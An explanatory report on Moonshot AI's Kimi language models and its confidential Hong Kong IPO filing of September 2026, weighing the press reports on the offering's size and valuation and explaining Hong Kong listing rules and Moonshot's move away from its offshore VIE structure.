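# Moonshot AI's confidential filing for a Hong Kong share listing in September 2026

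## Moonshot AI and the Kimi models

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and sells access to them under the name Kimi. In early September 2026 Bloomberg and other outlets reported that Moonshot had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) in Hong Kong, which would sell its shares to the public for the first time and list them on a stock exchange. Within a day the reported fundraising target rose from about $3 billion to as much as $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Export controls went after China’s chips*, and Moonshot had not confirmed the filing or the target.

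Yang Zhilin started the company in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yang, born in 1992, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and co-wrote the paper on Transformer-XL, a design that lets a language model use a longer stretch of earlier text. He also taught at Tsinghua and worked at Google and Meta, according to a Bloomberg report, *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon" and comes from his favourite Pink Floyd album.

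About 300 people work at Moonshot. Its backers include the Chinese internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan and the venture capital firm HSG, formerly Sequoia China, according to Gordon's *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026). CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) lists other venture firms, including IDG, 5Y and ZhenFund, and notes that some of this money comes from funds that invest in US dollars. By October 2026, private investors had valued the company at about $50 billion, according to Bloomberg.

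Moonshot's first product was the Kimi chatbot, released in October 2023. Moonshot promoted it for its ability to handle long texts, up to 200,000 Chinese characters in one conversation, and in March 2024 announced a version that took two million. One tracker ranked Kimi third among Chinese chatbots by monthly users in August 2024, and it had slipped to seventh by June 2025. Moonshot has since expanded into tools for programmers and office workers. Many are agents, programs in which a model carries out a task of many steps by itself, running searches and code as it goes. In an example from Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, an office worker points the desktop program Kimi Work at a folder of quarterly reports and asks for a comparison. The program reads the documents, looks up missing information, runs calculations and returns a spreadsheet or a presentation. Kimi Code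 does similar work on software. Moonshot sells these products by subscription and also sells other companies direct access to the models.

### Parameters, tokens and open weights

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next (K3, the model that made Moonshot famous, has about 160,000 to choose from). The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation. Each computation is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are the model's parameters, or weights. To set their values, the developer trains the model by running an enormous amount of text through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to make the correct next token more probable. The result is a set of files containing the parameters.

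Both stages require compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train a model and then run it. The developer pays for training before the model generates any revenue. The cost of running the model grows with use, since every token a customer sends or receives requires computation.

How much arithmetic depends on a distinction that comes up constantly in descriptions of Kimi. On Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, part of a site where developers share models, Moonshot gives K3 a total of 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. The active ones are those that the computer actually uses for a given token, here about 3.7 per cent of the total. Moonshot gets the figure so low with a design called a mixture of experts. Nearly every layer of the model contains 896 separate blocks, the experts, and for each token a small routing component selects 16 of them and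 skips the others. (Sixteen out of 896 is under 2 per cent. The active share comes out higher because some parts of the model, including two shared experts in each of those layers, handle every token.)

The number of active parameters determines how much computation K3 needs, while the total determines how much memory it needs. Running a model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so K3 performs roughly 200 billion operations per token. A model that used all of its 2.8 trillion parameters would need more than five trillion. The router may select any expert at any moment, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to be held in memory that the chips can access. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, even after Moonshot had compressed most of the parameters to about four bits each. *Kimi K3*,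 a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, repeats Moonshot's recommendation to run the model on linked systems of 64 or more AI chips.

K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them under the terms of a licence. News reports often call it "open-source", which slightly overstates its openness because Moonshot publishes the weights but not the training data. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) describes closed models as those that customers can reach only through a paid application programming interface (API). The developer keeps the weights private. A customer's software sends text to the developer's servers and receives the model's answer, and the customer pays by the token.

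Moonshot runs its own API and also publishes the weights, so a cloud company with enough chips can host the same model and sell access to it, though K3's licence puts conditions on the larger hosts. Other developers can also train the weights further and build on the result. In March 2026, Gordon reports, the US company Cursor acknowledged that its coding agent, Composer 2, ran on top of a Kimi model. Anyone can download K3, but it is so large that few organisations own the machines to run it, and most people who use it will be renting time on someone else's.

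### From K2 to K3.1 Pro

The current line begins with Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025. It had 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot aimed it at coding and agent work. Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* presented the release as an attempt to stay ahead of rivals such as DeepSeek. An update that September doubled the context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once, to 256,000 tokens.

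Moonshot released K2 Thinking in November 2025, having trained it to work through a problem at length before answering and to make 200 to 300 calls to outside tools in a row. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model and cited Moonshot as evidence of the "growing depth" of Chinese AI, as The Star reported in *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026).

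Moonshot then released two more versions at the same trillion-parameter scale. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of whether AI models can tell who wrote a passage, dates K2.5 to 27 January 2026 and K2.6 to 20 April. K2.5 added image and video processing and the ability to split a job among up to 100 copies of itself working in parallel. K2.6 could sustain longer programming jobs and use up to 300 parallel copies, with up to 4,000 coordinated steps between them, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers. A coding variant, K2.7 Code, came out in June.

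K3 was a much larger step, with 2.8 times K2's total parameters and just over three times its active ones. (Leung's article gives about 50 billion active parameters, but Moonshot's own page gives 104 billion.) The largest earlier open-weight model from another Chinese lab, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, had 1.6 trillion total parameters, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model*. K3 also expanded the context window to about a million tokens.

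K3's size alone would have made it slow on long documents, and part of its new design addresses this. In the standard design, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token rises as the text gets longer. K3 does this in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use what Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a theoretical paper on how models reach stored information, describes these layers as carrying a state of constant size. This state is in effect a running summary, which takes the same work to consult after a million tokens as after a thousand. Moonshot says this makes output up to 6.3 times faster on million-token inputs. It also says K3's design as a whole is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's at turning extra scale into performance. If the second figure is even roughly right, better design can partly make up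 for Moonshot's limited supply of chips.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current flagship, is the same size as K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more compute spent on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from bulk text. Most of that compute went into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to favour what scored well. The gains were in coding, 3D modelling and financial research. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot also removed cybersecurity material from parts of the training because it did not want to release weights that would advance the state of the art in hacking.

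Accounts of both recent models sometimes confuse the launch date with the date the weights were released. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. SemiAnalysis cites Moonshot's blog index and X post for that date, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives the same one. That day, customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's own products and API. Outsiders could not inspect the model or run it themselves, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set itself. Willison and SemiAnalysis both give that date, while *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* gives 26 July, a difference that time zones could explain.

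K3.1 Pro followed the same pattern. It reached the API on 23 October, and Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). They were on Hugging Face by 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). So Moonshot was the only company able to host each model for a little under two weeks.

### The Chinese field

Moonshot was not the best-known Chinese AI lab before K3, and it still does not have the highest sales. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model set off a fall in US technology shares. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs a hedge fund rich enough to pay for years of research, and the company is aiming for a Shanghai listing in 2027, according to *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026). Z.ai, also called Zhipu, was founded in Beijing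 in 2019 and makes the GLM models. In July, Bloomberg reported that it was on course for $1 billion of annual sales, well ahead of Moonshot. Z.ai and MiniMax, another start-up, both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and MiniMax has been working on a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, as Shepparton News reported. Alibaba owns part of Moonshot but also competes with it. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in its Qwen series. Meituan, another Moonshot shareholder, also has a large model, LongCat-2.0. The lead among these companies changed several times during 2026, and Moonshot took it with K3.

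### Two arguments from the filing

Commentators used news of the filing to make two larger points, one about US policy and one about US companies. The Next Web argued that Washington's export controls, which require a licence to supply advanced AI chips to China, restricted hardware but not capital, so a Chinese lab could still raise billions from international investors with American banks arranging the sale. The second argument was that cheap Chinese open-weight models would draw customers away from the US labs or force them to cut prices, reducing their gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running the models. This argument was already circulating in July, when Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) raised the prospect of US models becoming expensive niche products.

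## What was reported about the filing, and how firm it is

The public cannot read Moonshot AI's application, because Hong Kong lets some companies apply to list without publishing it. Outsiders know about it from anonymous people who talked to a few newsrooms, chiefly Reuters, Bloomberg and LatePost, a Chinese technology news outlet. Many other outlets then rewrote those stories, so it is better to judge how solid a claim is by how many newsrooms had their own sources, and how many people each cited, than by the number of articles.

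### From "no rush" to a shareholder resolution

At the end of 2025, Moonshot did not seem to need a listing. Yang wrote in an internal letter that the company was "in no rush for an IPO in the short term" and held more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash, according to The Star, which took the letter's contents from LatePost.

Then Z.ai and MiniMax listed, and by late March investors valued each at roughly $40 billion. On 26 March Bloomberg reported that Moonshot was in the early stages of considering a Hong Kong IPO and had held talks with Goldman Sachs and China International Capital Corporation (CICC), a Chinese investment bank. China Daily's reprint of the story, *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026), includes a warning from Bloomberg's sources that the talks might not lead to an IPO. Moonshot and Goldman declined to comment.

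In May Moonshot told shareholders that it planned to unwind its offshore corporate structure to clear the way for a listing, CnTechPost reported. Stronger evidence came in July, a few days after the K3 launch, when Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had sent its investors a formal resolution asking them to approve a Hong Kong listing. It also reported that the IPO could come within six months, or by about mid-January 2027. The sources for this story, *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, were also anonymous, but they were describing a document that had gone to every major backer, any of whom could easily have contradicted a false account.

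Moonshot's mainland company became a joint stock limited company on 29 July, according to corporate registration records cited in KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round*. Chinese companies normally make this change before they sell shares to the public, so it is good evidence that Moonshot was preparing to list, though it doesn't show that the company had applied.

### The August report that Moonshot denied

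In August IFR, a trade publication that covers share and bond sales, reported that Moonshot could apply to the exchange as early as that month and would probably raise about $3 billion. Moonshot called the report inaccurate. IPO Zaozhidao, a Chinese site that follows IPOs, understood that Moonshot would instead apply by 30 September and list by the end of 2026 or in the first quarter of 2027. KrASIA carried both versions.

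The denial looks odd in hindsight. LatePost reported on Wednesday 2 September that Moonshot had filed "this week", which began on Monday 31 August. IFR's date was therefore wrong by a few days at most, and correct if Moonshot filed on the Monday. Moonshot may have been objecting to the $3 billion figure or to the timing as it stood when IFR published, or it may have wanted to stop the coverage. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) treats the denial as a denial of the date.

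### Three days in September

Four newsrooms then reported on the application in quick succession.

| Date | Newsroom | Sources it cited | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | LatePost | None described; presented as an exclusive | Moonshot filed an A1 application that week; a private funding round was under way at $50 billion |
| 3 September | IFR | "People familiar with the matter" | A confidential filing; a target of about $3 billion; a listing in the last quarter of 2026 or the first of 2027 |
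| 3 September | Reuters | Three people on the filing, two on the valuation, one on the target | A confidential filing; a $50 billion valuation; a target of $3 billion |
| 4 September | Bloomberg | People familiar with the matter | A possible offering of $3 billion to $5 billion, as soon as 2026; Bank of America added to the banks |

The A1 is the exchange's formal application form. The financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reprinted LatePost's article as *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (roughly, "Moonshot secretly files with the Hong Kong exchange, formally starting its IPO"). The article doesn't give the size of the offering. The $3 billion figure first appeared in the September coverage a day later. The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4* gives IFR's version of it.

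Moonshot told LatePost that it would not comment on market rumours and had no information to disclose at present. Other outlets printed much the same words over the next day.

### A filing, a target, an upper bound and a valuation

Coverage in those three days conflated four things. The filing either happened or did not. The target is the sum Moonshot hopes to raise by selling shares, and it can change until the sale. The upper bound is the top of a range the company and its banks were considering. The valuation is the price of the whole company, and the $50 billion figure came from a private funding round, not from the IPO.

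The difference in scale is easy to lose. If Moonshot sold $3 billion of new shares at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, meaning the value before the new money goes in, the buyers would own a little under 6 per cent of the company. With $5 billion they would own about 9 per cent. (The IPO could of course value the company quite differently from the private round.)

**The filing** is close to certain. LatePost, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported it within three days, Reuters cited three people, and no newsroom has contradicted them. Some of the apparent confirmation is repetition. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, for example, credits LatePost. Moonshot's refusal to comment adds slight support, because only weeks earlier it had called IFR's story wrong. Such a refusal is not normally evidence either way, since companies preparing to list have good reasons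 to keep quiet.

The evidence for the **$3 billion target** is much weaker. Reuters attributed it to one person. IFR cited "people", but KrASIA describes IFR as a Reuters publication, so the two newsrooms may have relied on the same source. IFR had also printed this figure in the August report that Moonshot disowned. The evidence supports little more than that a target of about this size is plausible for a company valued at $50 billion.

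Only Bloomberg reported the $5 billion figure, which it gave as the top of a range. The $3 billion figure is the bottom of the same range, so the two don't really conflict. The reports don't show that Moonshot raised its target between Thursday and Friday. Bloomberg's sources may have known more about the range than Reuters' source did, or may have preferred to talk about the top of it.

**The $50 billion valuation** has more support than either offer size, but reports described it differently from month to month. In July it was a hope for a round on which talks had not yet begun, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). In August Moonshot told interested investors that the round would close on the 27th, according to KrASIA. On 2 September LatePost still described the round as in progress, so either the closing had been delayed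 or it had not yet been reported. The price was still under negotiation in early September, and outlets did not report that Moonshot had reached the valuation until October.

Bloomberg also named **the banks**, in two consistent reports five months apart. In March it named Goldman and CICC. In September it added Deutsche Bank as a sponsor (one of the banks that vet the company and vouch for its application) and Bank of America as overall coordinator (a role in running the share sale). None of the four banks has publicly confirmed its role.

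### How "up to $5bn" became "a $5bn IPO"

Bloomberg's wording on 4 September was tentative. Moonshot was "considering" an offering, the amount was a range, and the date was "as soon as this year". That evening, 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial site, kept "up to $5 billion" but changed "considering" to "plans". It attributed the news to "market information" rather than Bloomberg, so a reader could easily have taken it for a second, independent report.

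In its article on export controls, published the same day, The Next Web (TNW) went from Bloomberg's "up to $5bn" in the opening paragraph to "reportedly seeking $5bn" in the headline and "a $5bn listing" in a later passage about the fees American banks stand to earn. TNW also warned that the figure had moved since the day before, called it "a number that is still being briefed", and said it had not verified the size or the banks, but fewer readers will see those caveats than the headline. The Bamboo Works used the lower figure in its own headline, *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation with a $3 billion Hong Kong IPO*, so readers could find two different sizes for the same offering, each stated as fact.

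China Money Network had already made a worse version of this mistake in July. Bloomberg reported that month that a private funding round might value Moonshot at more than $30 billion, and the headline *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for $30 Billion IPO in Hong Kong* (2026) presented that valuation as the size of the share sale. The $30 billion figure is about ten times the target that IFR reported a few weeks later.

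Whether the offering raises $3 billion or $5 billion makes little difference to the larger arguments. Z.ai raised about $559 million in its January IPO and MiniMax HK$4.8 billion (about $615 million), so even the lower figure is more than twice their combined total. TNW uses this comparison to show how large Moonshot's offering would be, but leaves out the share sales that followed. In July, when the first restrictions on selling their shares expired, both companies sold more stock, and Z.ai alone raised HK$33.6 billion (about $4.3 billion), according to The Bamboo Works. An offering anywhere in Bloomberg's range would be very large for an AI company's first listing in Hong Kong, but by September the city's investors had already put a similar amount into a Chinese AI lab.

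### A possible Shanghai listing and a later date

A week after the filing, it was reported that Moonshot might also list in Shanghai. Semafor's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) attributed this to the company's need for cash and the crowded queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. The Shanghai listing would be on the STAR Market, the exchange's board for technology companies, and the Hong Kong listing might follow in the first quarter of 2027. That same week, regulators warned bankers not to flood the market with "low-quality" companies, according to a Financial Times report that Semafor cites.

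The Shanghai plan is the least certain part of the story. Moonshot was only "exploring" it, accounts from early October concentrate on Hong Kong, and *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) does not mention Shanghai. The $3 billion to $5 billion Moonshot hoped to raise was for Hong Kong alone, so it would not include any money raised in Shanghai.

The October reports gave the first quarter of 2027 as the target for the Hong Kong listing. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) and Kitson both give this date and present the $50 billion valuation as already reached. Moonshot was also preparing "early-look" meetings, where a company informally gauges large investors' interest before formally marketing its shares. These could start as early as October, according to a summary that ran beside The Business Times' *Moonshot execs in talks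 to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026).

Bloomberg had written "as soon as this year" in September, but IPO Zaozhidao in August and IFR in September had both given a window that ran into the first quarter of 2027. The October reporting dropped the early end of that window without moving the late end, so it doesn't clearly show a delay.

After the filing, China's internet regulator opened an investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cited people with knowledge of the matter. The investigation followed a 10 September report in which the US lab Anthropic alleged that the two companies had been routing sensitive user data to its Claude models. Kitson links the investigation to the listing and warns that both the timetable and the financial targets could change as a result. No one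 has reported that the regulator has asked Moonshot to delay the listing.

### The dispute with Recurrent.ai

On 12 October Reuters reported that Moonshot's top executives were in talks to settle a legal dispute with Recurrent.ai, a Moonshot shareholder, before the IPO. Yang founded Recurrent.ai, an AI software company, in 2016 with Zhang Yutao, now Moonshot's chief technology officer. Both men are still directors of Recurrent's holding company, according to corporate records. AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026) carries the Reuters text.

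Recurrent and some of its investors accuse the two of setting up Moonshot without permission from Recurrent's board, making false statements to its investors and enriching themselves at its expense. The case has been in arbitration in Hong Kong since 2024. Reuters saw a letter of 11 March 2026 in which Recurrent's lawyers made these accusations to Moonshot's investors. The lawyers also allege that servers holding vital language-model data were moved from Recurrent to a Moonshot subsidiary in April 2023 without authorisation, and that someone deleted other important data in September 2024 on Zhang Yutao's instructions. The letter contains no evidence for either of these claims, and Reuters could not verify its contents.

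The letter also mentions a possible separate case in the Cayman Islands against Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, a former Recurrent director. (Zhang Yutong and Zhang Yutao are different people.) Recurrent's lawyers allege that the president received a large stake in Moonshot and that those involved hid this from Recurrent's shareholders. Reuters could not confirm these allegations either.

Yang denies wrongdoing. In a 2024 social media post, which Reuters knew only through Chinese press accounts, he wrote that he had reached an agreement with Recurrent's board members about founding Moonshot, and that Zhang Yutong's pay reflected professional ability. David Morrison, a MinterEllison lawyer who represents Moonshot and the two founders of Recurrent, told Chinese media in November 2024 that the case "lacked both legal and factual basis".

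Recurrent received 9.5 per cent of Moonshot's original shares when the company began. It and its investors now want compensation equal to 10.5 per cent of those original shares, which one person told Reuters could be worth more than $700 million at the $30 billion valuation of a June funding round. On those figures the claim comes to about 2.3 per cent of Moonshot rather than 10.5 per cent, probably because new shares issued to later investors have diluted the original ones. At a $50 billion valuation the same stake would be worth nearly $1.2 billion, so the claim has become more expensive to settle as the company's valuation has risen.

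One person with knowledge of the dispute told Reuters that it was unlikely to derail the IPO, but that leaving it unresolved could complicate the listing by raising questions about governance, ownership and disclosure. Reuters' sources did not know whether a settlement was close. Moonshot, the Hong Kong exchange and the city's securities regulator declined to comment.

The Reuters story of 12 October is the last substantial report on the listing. It describes the IPO as still planned and the settlement talks as unfinished, and it mentions no public prospectus, regulatory approval or price for the shares.

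## How a confidential Hong Kong listing works, and why Moonshot moved its legal home to China

Moonshot had not published a prospectus by mid-October, which was normal because a company can complete most of the Hong Kong listing process before it has to publish anything. A company whose business is in mainland China also needs clearance from Beijing. To improve its chances of getting it, Moonshot spent part of 2026 moving its legal home from the Cayman Islands to China.

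### From the sponsors to the first trade

The company first appoints sponsors, who help it write a draft prospectus, known as the Application Proof. It submits this to the exchange with the A1 form. Staff at the exchange and the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), the city's securities regulator, send questions, and the company answers them and revises the draft.

In *Hong Kong Exchange Speeds Up Listing Reviews and Loosens Retail Allocation*, the law firm Skadden expects the two regulators to confirm within 40 business days that they have no material concerns. An application lasts six months, after which the company must renew it. If Moonshot filed at the start of September, its application would expire in early March 2027, a few weeks before the end of the first-quarter window reported in October.

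The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) reviews the plan separately. Since 31 March 2023, Chinese companies that want to list in Hong Kong or the United States have had to file with the CSRC and get approval from any other regulator that oversees their business, according to Kitco's *China's new rules for offshore listings spark concern about lengthy approval process* (2023). The 40-day target doesn't bind the CSRC, and Skadden warns that the CSRC's vetting can delay the Hong Kong hearing even if the local regulators finish quickly.

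At that hearing, the exchange's Listing Committee decides whether the company may list. If the company passes, it publishes a post-hearing information pack, which is close to the final prospectus. Its banks then begin bookbuilding, in which they ask large investors how many shares they would buy and at what price, and use the answers to set the offer price. The company issues the final prospectus, the public applies for shares, and trading starts soon afterwards.

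Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company, completed the confidential stage of this process in about three months. It reportedly filed confidentially in late March 2026, received CSRC approval in mid-June and passed its hearing on 23 June, the day its prospectus came out (Qi, 2026, *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*). At the same pace, Moonshot would have reached its hearing around the end of November, so the first-quarter target leaves room for a slower review.

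### What a confidential filing hides

When a company applies publicly, it posts its Application Proof on the exchange's website, along with an announcement naming the banks that will coordinate the sale (KPMG, 2025). Rivals, journalists and analysts can then read about its finances months before anyone can buy a share. At the end of March 2026, there were a record 366 active applications, excluding confidential filings, according to KPMG's *Chinese Mainland and Hong Kong IPO Markets* (2026).

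In May 2025 the exchange and the SFC began letting companies in biotechnology and what the rules call specialist technology keep their applications private. The SFC's *Joint announcement on launch of Technology Enterprises Channel* justified the change by saying that early disclosure of strategy, technology and listing plans could do disproportionate harm to young companies. A lawyer quoted by the South China Morning Post said about half of eligible companies used the option that year.

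The same announcement launched the Technology Enterprises Channel, and the two are easy to confuse. The channel offers advice through a specialised team that helps companies understand the rules before they apply, according to *Technology Enterprises Channel (TECH)*, a page by HKEX, the exchange's owner.

By the time Moonshot filed, it did not need to belong to either group. HKEX's *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026) records that the exchange extended the option to all new applicants on 24 July 2026, with immediate effect. The exchange now calls it a "non-public filing". Filing this way therefore no longer indicates which part of the listing rules Moonshot is using, although a few months earlier it would have been a fairly good clue.

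Companies that file confidentially can keep the draft prospectus and the list of coordinating banks private until after the hearing. They must publish the post-hearing pack before bookbuilding starts or before they give large investors a draft prospectus, whichever comes first. A company that is also listing elsewhere at about the same time may have to publish sooner, because it must publish in Hong Kong as soon as it publishes similar information in the other market. This could affect Moonshot if it pursued the Shanghai listing it was said to be exploring.

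HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026), which sets out the July changes in full, reports that 12 per cent of respondents opposed the extension, and some argued that it would leave investors and analysts too little time to study a company. The exchange replied that the post-hearing pack is more reliable than an early draft, which may change a good deal during vetting. It also declined to set a minimum period between the pack's publication and the share offer. Moonshot's audited revenue, losses and full list of shareholders could therefore all become public at once, shortly before the sale.

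Under the exchange's guidance before July, the September leaks might have forced Moonshot to publish its draft. Confidential applicants had to maintain secrecy, and the exchange could order publication if they failed. The exchange dropped that guidance in its review, partly because some companies have to disclose their plans under rules at home.

A company still may not release promotional material about its share sale in Hong Kong until the exchange has reviewed the material. If the company does so earlier, the exchange can suspend vetting or delay the timetable.

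### Chapter 18C

Companies normally need a record of profits or substantial revenue to list on the exchange's main board. Chapter 18C of the listing rules, in force since March 2023, offers another way in for specialist technology companies, a category that includes AI developers. It divides them into two groups:

| Type of company | Revenue in the last audited year | Minimum market value at listing |
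|---|---|---|
| Commercial | At least HK$250 million (about $32 million) | HK$4 billion (about $510 million) |
| Pre-commercial | Below that level | HK$8 billion (about $1 billion) |

The market value requirements have been temporarily lowered from HK$6 billion and HK$10 billion for applications submitted by 31 August 2027, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The July 2026 reforms did not change the revenue figure.

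At $50 billion, Moonshot would be worth nearly a hundred times the minimum for a commercial company. The chapter's three-year track record requirement is harder to meet, because Moonshot started in March 2023 and won't have completed three full calendar years until the end of 2026.

No source confirms that Moonshot is using Chapter 18C. The Bamboo Works describes it as a clear route for a company of this kind but doesn't say that Moonshot chose it. KPMG counts six listings under the chapter in the first quarter of 2026, compared with five in all of 2025. Its list includes MiniMax, with the "P" that the exchange adds to the names of pre-commercial companies.

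Until July, a company that could pass the ordinary financial tests had to use the ordinary route. Now it can choose either route, and if it picks Chapter 18C, it no longer has to show that it has received substantial money from experienced outside investors. One of the ordinary tests is based on market value and revenue and does not require a profit, so Moonshot might qualify for both routes even if it is losing money.

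### Red chips, VIEs and H shares

The structure Moonshot gave up is easiest to understand by following what an investor actually owns. There are three common arrangements for a Chinese business that lists in Hong Kong:

- **Red chip, by ownership:** investors own shares in a Cayman Islands company → the Cayman company owns the mainland business.
- **Red chip, by contract (VIE):** investors own shares in a Cayman company → the Cayman company owns a mainland subsidiary → the subsidiary has contracts with the operating business. The founder or other Chinese citizens own the operating business itself.
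- **H shares:** investors own shares in the mainland company directly.

VIE stands for variable interest entity, an accounting term for a business that another company controls without owning. The contracts pass the profits to the subsidiary and give it the power to make decisions. Companies adopted the arrangement about two decades ago to get around limits on foreign investment in fields such as media and telecommunications, according to The Standard's *China targets listing structure of offshore IPOs to require ministry approval*. Its weakness is that investors hold no shares in the operating business, so they depend on the contracts and have to enforce them if the owners break them.

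Moonshot used the contract version. Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) reported that Yang held about 79 per cent of the mainland entity, while Moonshot's backers had put more than $2.2 billion into the offshore side. Those investors had a claim on the mainland business through the Cayman company and its contracts, so Yang's 79 per cent stake is a poor measure of his share of Moonshot's value.

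An H-share listing removes these layers, but China's foreign exchange controls can restrict how foreign shareholders take their money out when they sell. Existing investors also have to hold their shares for 12 months after the listing, according to an industry adviser quoted in *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times.

### Beijing turns against offshore structures

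The share of Chinese companies' Hong Kong listings that used offshore structures was already falling before 2026, mainly because direct listings, by companies registered in mainland China, were increasing. ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* gives CSRC figures compiled by the law firm Han Kun. Direct listings rose from 38 in 2024 to 102 in 2025, while indirect listings, through an offshore parent, went from 31 to 29. The indirect share fell from 45 to 22 per cent.

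The pressure became public on 17 March 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026) reported that regulators were discouraging applications from red-chip companies and had told some to change their structure first, but had not banned them. Reuters reported the next day that the CSRC had confirmed giving some companies this guidance. Bankers expected delays of at least six months and thought some companies might abandon their plans because of the cost.

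Companies with VIEs had the most difficulty getting clearance. Caixin counted only 28 of them among the 470 listing plans filed with the CSRC between the start of the 2023 rules and 17 April 2026. The regulator had cleared one, the Hangzhou start-up Manycore Tech, on 12 February, and none in the next two months. A company that wanted to keep a VIE had to persuade the CSRC that it needed one.

### How Moonshot moved onshore

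Moonshot first sought an exemption that would let it keep its structure, and its May notice to shareholders followed that attempt, CnTechPost reported, citing Bloomberg. The published accounts say its chances had come to look slim but do not describe a formal refusal, so Moonshot may have given up before the regulator reached a decision.

The hard part of the move was dealing with the investors. A venture fund that had invested dollars in the Cayman company held shares there, along with any terms it had negotiated on selling them or demanding its money back. Caixin expected Moonshot to have to renegotiate exits, redemption rights and share options, and estimated that fully unwinding the Cayman structure would take 6 to 12 months, plus time for regulatory reviews.

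Moonshot planned to keep its dollar investors by setting up a joint venture, a company with both foreign and Chinese shareholders. Bloomberg's sources said the change would not affect Moonshot's access to dollar funds "for now".

That leaves out most of what an investor would want to know. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* asked whether the funds would have to replace their dollar agreements with renminbi equivalents, which could change their rights in the listed company, but Moonshot had not publicly answered. It is also unclear how much foreign ownership regulators will accept in a company that builds language models. Caixin calls this a grey area because the models also come under rules on data security, privacy and algorithms.

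The mainland entity became a joint stock company in July, the form it needs to issue H shares, but that did not mean the rest of the overhaul was done. KrASIA could not confirm from mainland records that every change was complete, and noted that the records might be out of date. In September The Information said Moonshot had already gone through the overhaul. If the work began in May, Moonshot took less than four months to file, well under Caixin's estimate. It may have prepared early or moved unusually fast, or some of the unwinding may have continued after it filed.

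### StepFun and MiniMax

StepFun, a Shanghai developer of large language models, acted before Moonshot. It turned its main Shanghai entity into a joint stock company on 3 April. Caixin took this as preparation for an H-share listing and a sign that StepFun would probably end its own VIE.

StepFun had less to gain from staying offshore. Its backers include state-linked funds and the private equity arm of the insurer China Life. State shareholders need approvals to invest through an offshore company, and a regulator could reasonably ask why a business with so much domestic money needed one. Moonshot had raised far more of its money offshore, so it had a stronger case for an exemption but faced a more complicated restructuring when it gave up on getting one.

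MiniMax avoided the problem by listing in January 2026, two months before the restrictions became public, using a Cayman company and a VIE. Z.ai listed the same week as a mainland joint stock company, under the formal name Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited. In January, then, a Chinese AI lab could still list in Hong Kong through either a Cayman or a mainland company.

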